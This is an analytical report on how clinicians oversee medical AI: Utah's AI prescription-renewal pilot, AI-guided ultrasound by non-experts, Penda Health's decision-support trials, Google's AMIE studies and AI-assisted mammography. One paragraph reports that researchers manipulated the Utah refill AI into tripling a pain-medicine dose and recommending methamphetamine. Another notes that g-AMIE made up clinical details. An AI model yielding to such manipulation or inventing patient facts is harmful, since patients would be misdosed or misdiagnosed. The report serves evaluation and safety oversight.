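In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals are those the AI completed, the rate is slightly over 2%, which is consistent with the 3% from the spring. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%.

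### What agreement with company physicians can show

The physicians who reviewed the early cases work with Doctronic. Their reviews are useful before anyone lets the software act alone. They can expose crude mistakes, and agreement shows that the AI mostly does what licensed doctors would do with the same information.

The reviewers' agreement with the AI doesn't show that the renewals were right. They judged a recommendation that the AI had already made, which tends to make people agree, and they had a commercial tie to the company that made the AI. They may also have lacked the same facts as the AI. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but a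 Surescripts record doesn't reliably show: kidney tests, blood pressure trends, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and neither the AI nor the reviewer can see the blood test, they can agree on a renewal and both be wrong.

In the 9% of recommendations that the first reviewer didn't accept, physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. This reflects well on the AI in one respect, because the doctors weren't finding that it had misread the answers. But it also means that the pilot's main gap is in its data, which more cases of the same kind won't fill.

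Doctronic has also said there were no adverse events. While a physician reviews every renewal in advance, that result reflects the AI and the physician together. However bad a recommendation is, it won't lead to an adverse event if the reviewer stops it. The state's update after about three months is more useful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none of Doctronic's disagreements with clinicians rated above "minor-to-moderate" on a published scale of medical risk, though the company assigned the ratings itself.

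A better test would use physicians with no tie to the company, give them the patient's full record and hide the AI's recommendation until they had decided. It would also follow patients for some months to see who ended up in hospital. Utah has done part of this by starting an independent review, which relies on 10 volunteer clinicians.

### How much a clean record proves

Even if the reviewers had found no serious errors in the first 250 cases, the true rate could still be above zero, because a rare error might not have come up yet. If the software makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest p reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, this value is almost exactly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

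| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible true rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase One) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 (Phase Two) | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 (both phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but a clean record can't show that it is. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 clean cases rises to 2.4%. It further assumes that future patients will resemble the first ones, which may not be true of a service that begins with curious early users and then expands.

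Rare harms are hard to detect in a pilot. Suppose a renewal causes a serious bleed or a dangerous heart rhythm once in 10,000 cases. The chance of seeing even one such case in the first 1,250 is about 12%. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the pilot would need 30,000 cases without either harm. At the 2026 pace of requests, that would take almost 10 years, even if every request ended in a renewal.

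Phase Three doesn't solve the problem. If the service handles 1,000 renewals in a month, a 5% sample is 50 cases, and finding no errors in those 50 is compatible with an error rate of 6%. The monthly samples can be combined, but only if the software stays the same.

Counting ordinary cases therefore can't show that the software is safe from rare harms. The team has to reduce the risk in other ways, above all by leaving the most dangerous drugs off the list. It can also test rare situations by giving the software simulated patients who, for example, mention black stools while taking a blood thinner. The team would learn more about how the software handles bleeding from two hundred such cases than from thousands of requests for cholesterol tablets, but simulations only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

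Deliberate attacks are another way to test the software. In March, security researchers announced that they had tricked the system behind Utah's refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). They said that flaws persisted after they alerted the company. The state says that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs. That may well be right, since most people renewing a blood pressure prescription aren't trying to fool the system, but for the same reason, ordinary renewals would not have exposed the flaws, no matter how many there were.

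### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a refill isn't a clerical task, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, they warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

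The state refused the next day. In its letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. The state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot. It invited the board, which has only an advisory role, to look at the data and comment on future proposals.

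The reply deals well with the risk in Phase One but hardly addresses the board's worry about what happens when the physician stops checking. The board also describes refills as they are handled in good practice, which is not always common practice. According to the memo on health records, a covering doctor often approves renewals from a queue with limited review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. If that is the alternative, the AI's standard set of questions could be an improvement. Neither side had figures on how patients fare under either arrangement. The state promised to track adherence, safety and cost when it announced the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Three months in, it had no robust evidence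 of benefit because it had left most of those measures for later phases.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the approach a flawed regulatory playbook. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Bressman and other outside experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but they think it should first meet standards like those for doctors, who undergo years of testing before they are licensed. Perrone also reports that the five-member board overseeing the refill program consists of AI specialists and includes no doctors.

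The board's concerns had some effect. In the May memo, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a recent blood test on file.

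As a general compromise on records, the office would require Doctronic to ask patients to share their health record or accept a free telehealth appointment, but patients could decline both. The office argued that making this compulsory would shut out people without a regular doctor (about 22% of Utah adults, on one estimate), who may need the service most. It also thought the safety gain would be modest because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memo's proposal for chlorthalidone also acknowledges that at least one drug on the list needs a test.

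### Updates and rules for withdrawing authority

If the supplier changes the underlying model after 1,000 clean cases, that record doesn't apply to the new version. Starting from zero after every corrected spelling mistake would be excessive, but each new version needs a test proportionate to the change. A hospital can keep a fixed set of cases, including every serious mistake the program has made, and run each new version on them. After a larger change, it can repeat the silent trial for a week or two, or go back to reviewing the program's output before release until the new version has its own record. The hospital can only do this if the contract requires the supplier to announce updates.

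Doctronic promises in its proposal to update its clinical guidelines and safety parameters regularly and to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. These changes may improve the system, but it only moves forward through the proposal's three phases, even after an update.

The team also needs to decide, before launch, what would make it take authority away from the software. The Utah agreement lets either party end it at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations, the state can demand a plan and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement doesn't name any condition that would require the state to stop the pilot, and after a year of good publicity the state may be reluctant to do so.

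Legion Health's pass marks come closer to a usable rule, though they are less strict than they look. More than 98% agreement on 250 requests allows up to four disagreements, and a system with four could have a true disagreement rate of about 4%. Doctronic's early results would have failed on either measure (91% or 97%), although the two companies' figures may not be strictly comparable.

A practice could combine such a threshold with rules that don't depend on averages. If both reviewers consider a single renewal dangerous, the practice might stop the software from renewing that drug until someone has found the cause. If many more pharmacists start questioning renewals, it might return to reviewing them before release. A fall in escalations also deserves attention, because the software may have improved or may have started missing problems. Whoever watches these figures must have the power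 to switch the software off, and the practice needs a plan for the patients whose tablets run out that week.

### The newer pilots and oversight after launch

In early July, doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's refill orders, and Perrone reported that the company expected to move soon to full automation. The agreement requires it to go through Phase Two first, with a retrospective review of every decision. The agreement's initial 12-month term from signing ended in late October. It allows one extension of up to a year, which the state has presumably granted, since the service was apparently still open in November.

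Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the pilots involved Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic and Legion, and that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and they have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In the acne pilot an AI may issue a first prescription, which no state had allowed before. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of treatment, so it is a bigger step than a renewal, and it makes sense to begin with full review.

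Outside evaluators are a real improvement on a company's own physicians, but it is unclear whether anyone will still be checking in three years, and experience elsewhere is not encouraging. A 2026 review of 12 deployments found no formal clinician oversight after launch. That sample is small, but Oskrochi and colleagues (2025) found the same gap on a larger scale in England, where safety assurance was missing for digital technology in use at NHS trusts.

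The reason is probably money as much as neglect. A launch has a budget and a deadline, while monitoring is a permanent cost that produces nothing visible when all goes well. If a renewal service grows to 10,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample is 500 prescriptions. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take a physician about 42 hours every month.

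## Delegating to nurses, technicians and assistants who use AI

In many teams, the clinician who delegates a task never uses the software involved. For example, a doctor in a rural clinic might ask a technician to scan a breathless man's lungs using an ultrasound machine with software that helps her position the probe. The five rights of delegation still apply, but the results now depend partly on the software, so the doctor can't judge them by the technician's skill alone.

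### Three things to check

The doctor needs to know what the technician can do without the software, whether the software suits the task, and how well the two perform together.

This technician may not be able to scan at all without the software, which is why the clinic bought it. She still has to do the rest of the job unaided, which includes noticing if the man is getting worse, recognising a picture that is too poor to use, and knowing what to do if the program freezes. A nurse who takes histories with the help of AI prompts, however, also needs to be able to take them without the prompts, because patients will keep arriving when the system is down.

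To judge the software, the doctor can start with the clinic's own tests and the manufacturer's statement of intended use. Elnaeem (2026) points out in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that regulators clear these programs for particular views, patients and kinds of user.

Testing the technician and the software separately does not show how well they will perform together, because the same separate results can lead to very different numbers of missed problems. Suppose the technician, working alone, misses 20 of every 100 problems, and the software flags 80 of every 100. If the software flags the same share of the problems she misses, it will catch 16 of those 20. The pair then misses four if she acts on all 16 warnings, but 12 if she dismisses half of them. If the software tends to miss the same faint signs that she does, it might catch only five of the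 20, and the pair would miss at least 15.

The only way to find out is to test the technician and the AI together. One expert could rescan some of the technician's patients, and a second could judge both sets of images without knowing who made them. As with the first renewals in Utah, a few good results can only rule out gross problems.

### AI-guided ultrasound by non-experts

Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025) used much the same design in the best-known study of lung scanning, *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*. They recruited 176 adults with shortness of breath at four sites. Each patient had one scan by a health worker with AI guidance and one by an expert without it. Five expert readers, who didn't know who had made the scans, judged 98.3% of the health workers' scans to be of diagnostic quality, which was not significantly different from the experts'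 result.

The program scores the ultrasound image as the operator moves the probe over eight zones of the chest, and starts recording when the score is high enough. It also marks B-lines, bright vertical streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. Operators who weren't physicians attended a 30-minute presentation and had two and a half hours of supervised practice, then had to complete a full scan on each of three people. That test covered the workflow rather than the quality of the clips.

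According to the supplement by Baloescu and colleagues, four of the 21 operators were physicians with previous experience of lung ultrasound, and they made 38 of the scans. The others were 12 nurses, three medical assistants, a phlebotomist and a pharmacy technician. Including the physicians' scans hardly affects the result, because only three scans failed overall. Even if the other staff made all three, about 98% of their 138 scans were usable.

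Hearts are harder to scan than lungs, and results outside hospitals have been worse. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, followed six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in rural and remote Australia. None had scanned a heart before. They had online lessons, a day of practical training and feedback by video if they asked for it. A senior sonographer scored the images, and one reader elsewhere took the measurements.

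Of 181 patients, 72% had usable images from beside the breastbone and 55% had usable images from the tip of the heart, but only 45% (81 patients) had both. Wright and colleagues consider this good enough for occasional use when no sonographer is available, but not for routinely shifting the work to non-experts. Scans by doctors and by people with more practice initially looked better, but not after the analysis accounted for differences between individual operators. The study had only 10 operators, too few to show much about who learns fastest.

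Two smaller studies had conflicting results on whether AI guidance helps beginners. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) asked 14 novices and 10 experienced trainee doctors to record one difficult heart view with and without AI. The guidance improved the experienced group's images but not the novices'. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, a randomised trial at Stanford, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) lent 38 trainee doctors portable scanners for two weeks, half of them with AI guidance. The doctors who had guidance then produced better images and completed a five-view scan in about two and a half minutes, compared with nearly four and a half for the others.

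The Stanford trial used a different make of scanner for the final test, apparently without the guidance. If so, it tested whether practice with AI leaves people more able to work without it, which is particularly useful for a delegating doctor to know. The results were encouraging, but all the trainees scanned the same healthy volunteer or actor, and they had used their scanners only about five times each.

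### From the image to a decision

The lung study tested whether staff could obtain a good image. Someone still has to interpret the image and decide what to do about it, and each of these steps can fail separately. Baloescu's own proposal is for nurses or community health workers to scan while a physician elsewhere reviews the clips (AuntMinnie, *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users*).

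*AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* shows that usable images don't guarantee accurate interpretation. In this study, intensive care staff with limited ultrasound training obtained usable heart views in about 96% of scans, but the software's estimate of how well the heart was pumping detected only 56–70% of the cases of seriously weak function. A doctor who relied on that estimate could miss three or four of every 10 such patients.

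AI can also help people interpret scans. *Advances in bedside imaging* reports that one tool raised non-experts' accuracy in reading lung scans from 68.1% to 93.4%. Experts in the original study, *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, achieved 95.0%. The bedside part of that study involved only 14 clinicians and seven patients, and researchers have tested the tool mainly in severe dengue and sepsis. A clinic that sees mostly heart failure would need to test it on its own patients.

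Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. The Australian study is part of AGILE-Echo, a randomised trial comparing AI-guided heart scans with usual care. TrialX's *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Echocardiography to assIst cardiovascuLar Patient managEment* lists the trial as still recruiting.

### The Penda Health studies

The largest studies of less specialised staff working with AI come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. These officers are licensed to see patients on their own, so no doctor delegates each visit to them. But Penda, as their employer, must check the same three things.

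Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record while the officer fills it in, but the officer makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it before continuing.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers at each of 15 clinics. Then 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records from nearly 40,000 visits, without knowing which officers had used AI (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

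These are relative reductions, and the published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. That is a real improvement, but the reviewers still found treatment errors in about half the visits. They saw only the records, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer notes, which may have made some care look better than it was. Pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

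The tool had little effect on treatment until Penda started coaching its staff. In the first month, officers who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and showed officers how they compared with their peers. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. Officers with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it.

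*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that began four days after that study ended. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

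After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment presumably reversed the direction of the effect because the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. Some officers in the control group may also have used the tool during the earlier study, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records, much as Korom and colleagues had.

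In a review of 1,000 red alerts, a panel of family physicians rated about 92% of the software's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

The software usually gave licensed clinicians sound advice, but the clinicians using it still often made decisions that the panel couldn't defend. Testing the officers and the software separately would not have predicted this. The panel may have been too harsh, since an officer in the room can have good reasons that they don't record. One officer in the earlier study complained that the tool advised against injections even after a note that the patient was vomiting everything. But such reasons probably don't explain most of the 716 decisions that the panel rejected.

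An officer can also do better with the software than alone. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. The software can't detect heart sounds, so Njeri still needed the skill to recognise the murmur.

### How the arrangement goes wrong

A beginner may not be able to tell when the software is wrong. The panel in the Penda trial judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An experienced clinician has a fair chance of noticing such advice, but the people who need the software most are the least likely to notice it. In the lung program, an operator who can't get a good picture of a zone within a minute may save the best clip so far. A technician could easily assume that all eight saved clips are adequate.

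The supervisor usually sees only the finished result. Some Penda officers used to write up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the AI's warning came too late. The completed record might look much the same as if the warning had come in time. In three of the 12 safety reports from the first Penda study, the necessary details had never reached the record or the patient had left early, so neither the software nor a supervisor reading the notes could have identified what was missing.

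A delegated task may also gradually expand. A doctor first asks the technician whether there is fluid in a patient's lungs. The scans are good, so colleagues begin to request them for suspected pneumonia, and someone asks the technician to take a quick look at the heart valves as well. Soon doctors treat a clear lung scan as a reason to send patients home. Nobody has tested the technician and the software on these new tasks, however small each request seems. Wright and colleagues point out, for example, that AI systems don't currently guide Doppler, the technique for measuring blood flow through the valves. The clinic can limit this expansion by writing the permitted question on the request form and regularly checking requests against it.

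### A handover from a technician to a physician

A good handover gives the physician some of the information missing from the finished scan. In this invented example, a technician has scanned a breathless 71-year-old man, and the physician is at another site.

| Part of the handover | What the technician writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Is there fluid in the lungs? Breathless for two days. |
| What the software did | Guided the scan and automatically recorded seven of eight zones. Marked B-lines in two zones on each side. |
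| What the technician did | Confirmed his identity. Scanned him sitting up because he couldn't lie flat. Saved the best available clip of the lower left zone after a minute without a good picture. Measured his oxygen level at 2:10 pm: 93%. |
| What nobody has checked | No physician has read the clips or confirmed the B-lines. The lower left clip may be too poor to show fluid. No one has scanned his heart. |
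| When to call back | Physician to call by 2:40 pm. Technician to call sooner if his oxygen falls below 92%, the limit the physician set, or if he has chest pain or becomes more breathless. If there is no answer, she calls the emergency number. |

The line about what nobody has checked matters most, because the scan looks complete without it. The program's final summary page highlights the B-lines it found in each zone. If the physician reads only that page, no person has checked the software's interpretation of the scan. He needs to open the clips, starting with the poor-quality one, and then tell the technician what he has decided and who will act on it.

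Elnaeem notes that in the United States a physician usually signs the final report, whereas in the United Kingdom suitably qualified sonographers can issue their own. In either case, Elnaeem wants the operator to check the AI's measurements and labels against the live image and to record how AI contributed. A beginner can record how AI contributed but can't reliably verify its labels, so the physician takes over that check. No trial has tested whether handing over the check in this way prevents harm.

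### The people who support the arrangement

Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, says the skills needed to introduce AI can be shared across a team, so no one person has to have them all. In practice, a clinic needs at least a clinical lead, someone to check medicines and someone who can fix the software.

The clinical lead should be a named person who decides which staff may use the software for which tasks, reads the incident reports and can stop its use. Penda's quality team did much of this work, and tracked unresolved red alerts to see whether officers were acting on the advice. This measure is good, but a lead who rewards staff for clearing alerts also rewards them for complying with alerts that are wrong. It would be sensible to review some cases in which staff followed the advice as well as those in which they didn't.

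*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) notes that pharmacists are already part of many care teams. They can provide a check that doesn't depend on the software. In one of Penda's safety reports, an officer using AI Consult prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and the tool failed to suggest a safer one. A pharmacist might have caught the error before the patient took the medicine, but only if the pregnancy was noted on the prescription or the patient mentioned it.

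Informatics staff keep the software working as the clinical lead intended. At Penda, they found that responses slowed when many officers used the tool at the same time, and they cut the average wait to under three seconds. During the trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. The most serious failure came early in the first study, when red alerts were not reliably visible. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had repeatedly recommended oxygen and reassessment of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer ever saw the alerts.

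Few rural clinics have a quality team like Penda's. One doctor may have to be the clinical lead, with help from a pharmacist in the next town and, for technical problems, the supplier's helpline. That can work on weekdays, but if nobody can read a scan on a Saturday, the technician needs instructions to send a breathless patient straight to hospital.

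## Arranging the review of work done by software

Software can produce notes, replies and prescriptions much faster than anyone can read them. A clinic therefore has to decide which outputs a clinician will check, and whether the clinician will check them before or after they take effect.

Suppose an online clinic uses software to interview 12 patients an hour by text and write a note and a draft reply for each. The table shows five ways to arrange the review, with illustrative times that assume an interview lasts 15 minutes and a doctor needs four minutes to check a finished case. A sample is one case in 10. The software escalates one case in four, and each escalated case takes the doctor eight minutes.

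| Arrangement | What it can catch | Doctor's time per hour of operation | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Harm during the conversation, such as distress or an overlooked emergency | 180 minutes | First trials with patients |
| Review before release | A wrong note or reply, before it reaches the patient | 48 minutes | Advice, prescriptions and anything hard to undo |
| Retrospective review of every case | Individual mistakes, if there is still time to correct them | 48 minutes | Reversible actions by newly introduced software |
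| Retrospective review of a sample | Common faults and gradual decline, but few individual mistakes | 5 minutes | Low-risk work with a good record |
| Review of escalated cases only | Problems that the software recognises | 24 minutes | Tasks with clear limits, if a sample covers the rest |

Live watching takes the most time because the doctor has to sit through the whole conversation. Some services use a looser version. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). One doctor could probably follow several conversations this way, but a doctor has to be on duty whenever patients are writing.

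If a doctor reviews drafts before release, every patient has to wait for her, including those whose drafts are fine. Reviewing every case afterward, as Utah's pilot does in its second phase, takes just as much of her time, but she can do it when she is less busy. The clinic should base her deadline on how quickly a mistake could do harm. If she checks renewals only on Fridays, a patient who got the wrong dose on Monday may already have taken it for four days.

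Reviewing a sample of cases helps estimate how often the software goes wrong but does little to protect any particular patient. If a clinic sees 100 patients a day and the software makes a serious mistake once in 200 cases, a serious mistake will happen about every two days. A doctor who checks one case in 10 will come across one about every 20 days, by which time the software will have made about 10.

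Reviewing only escalated cases works when the software can detect which cases it can't handle. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends nurse-midwives the questions it can't answer, and they vote on a reply. Escalation doesn't catch a confident wrong answer, because no reviewer sees it. A clinic that relies on escalation also needs to review a random sample of the cases the software didn't escalate.

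### The g-AMIE study

In July 2025, Vedadi's team at Google tested review before release with g-AMIE (for "guardrailed"), a version of the company's research system AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice, such as naming a likely diagnosis or suggesting a test. A second program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that break this rule. When g-AMIE has enough information, it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections, and ends the conversation.

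The software then drafts a note in the standard order that American doctors use: what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message that explains the diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician reads both, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision and can make it hours after the interview.

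Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. They went through each one once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

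| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages that reviewers accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Scenarios in which edits failed to improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

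Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that ratio, a physician who could complete three typed consultations an hour could review five cases. That gain is useful but modest, given that the software does the whole interview and writes all the documents. The comparison is between two separate studies, and typing is a slow way to consult, so the saving over an ordinary office visit could be smaller. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from the human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

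The most surprising result is that the physicians' edits rarely improved the diagnosis in the g-AMIE scenarios. They improved it in four of the 60 scenarios, made no difference in 43 and worsened it in 13. Edits generally helped when a person had done the interview.

### What the edits imply for sign-off

One reason is that g-AMIE left little to correct. Its full list of diagnoses included the right one in 91.7% of scenarios, so a reviewer who changed the list was more likely to remove a good suggestion than to add a missing one. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, in which unusually good drafts tend to get worse when someone changes them and weak ones tend to get better.

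A doctor's signature therefore can't count as a second layer of accuracy unless someone has measured what it adds. It still means that a licensed person has taken responsibility for the message, and it gives that person a chance to stop a disastrous one. The study measured whether reviewers improved typical drafts, and its sixty scenarios are far too few to show how often they would catch a rare dangerous one.

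Approval can become a habit. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that someone who routinely passes every output is a gate in the process and provides no oversight. The opposite problem also appeared with g-AMIE. Across all three groups, physicians saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed, but much of their editing didn't improve the result.

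The reviewers' edits tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up advice but worsen its choice of tests, and they consistently corrected details it had made up. In one draft, g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A clinic could reasonably ask reviewers to concentrate on whether the note matches the conversation, whether the patient needs to be seen sooner, and whether the follow-up is practical. It could also ask them to write down a reason before changing the diagnosis. This advice rests on one simulated study, so a clinic that adopts it should compare its own drafts before and after editing.

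The study may also have been unfair to the reviewers, who had no training in the task and could only send the message or request a consultation, although several wanted to ask the patient a question. Independent raters thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE cases, but reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of what the documents were for. Reviewers made some edits for billing or to help the next clinician rather than to improve the diagnosis.

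Actors with scripted illnesses are also easier to interview than patients who ramble, forget their medicines or leave out the thing that worries them. Everything happened in text, so nobody could notice that a patient was pale or short of breath. The clinicians who interviewed patients were at a disadvantage because they are used to linking their questions to advice. The model behind g-AMIE, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old, and a newer one might leave reviewers even less to correct. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the project and employed all its researchers.

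### AMIE with real patients

In the first study of AMIE with real patients, the conversations were watched live. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 people with urgent-care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. Each had a text conversation with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before the appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses before any doctor had approved them.

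One of seven physicians watched each conversation over a video call with a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to stop the chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the software, or a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. They then spoke with the patient to correct any mistakes.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation between AMIE and a patient. They added something on three occasions: to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek urgent care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced in October that the study had appeared in The Lancet. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that in the Lancet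 version, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

The absence of stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but by the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The task was also made safer because the practice's triage staff had already identified patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded people known to be pregnant or who had a mental health complaint. The study had no comparison group.

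A physician gave her full attention to 100 conversations, which resulted in a handful of remarks. That was reasonable for a first study, because nobody could know beforehand that the conversations would go so well. It would make little sense as a permanent arrangement, since the physician could have taken the history herself in the same time.

The next step was less reliable. Research staff emailed the transcript and a summary to the doctor who would see the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read either. It is unknown whether doctors read them before the other 38 visits. Some who read the material found it inefficient because it arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once. Still, 33 of the 44 who had read it found it helpful. A clinic that relies on doctors reading material before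 a visit should put it in the record they already open, and check that they open the material.

None of this shows how well physicians would correct g-AMIE's drafts for real patients. Google is running a randomised study with the virtual-care company Included Health, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### When software decides how much review a case gets

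Breast screening offers much stronger evidence for a different arrangement. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which software scored the images for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

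*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

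| Result | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

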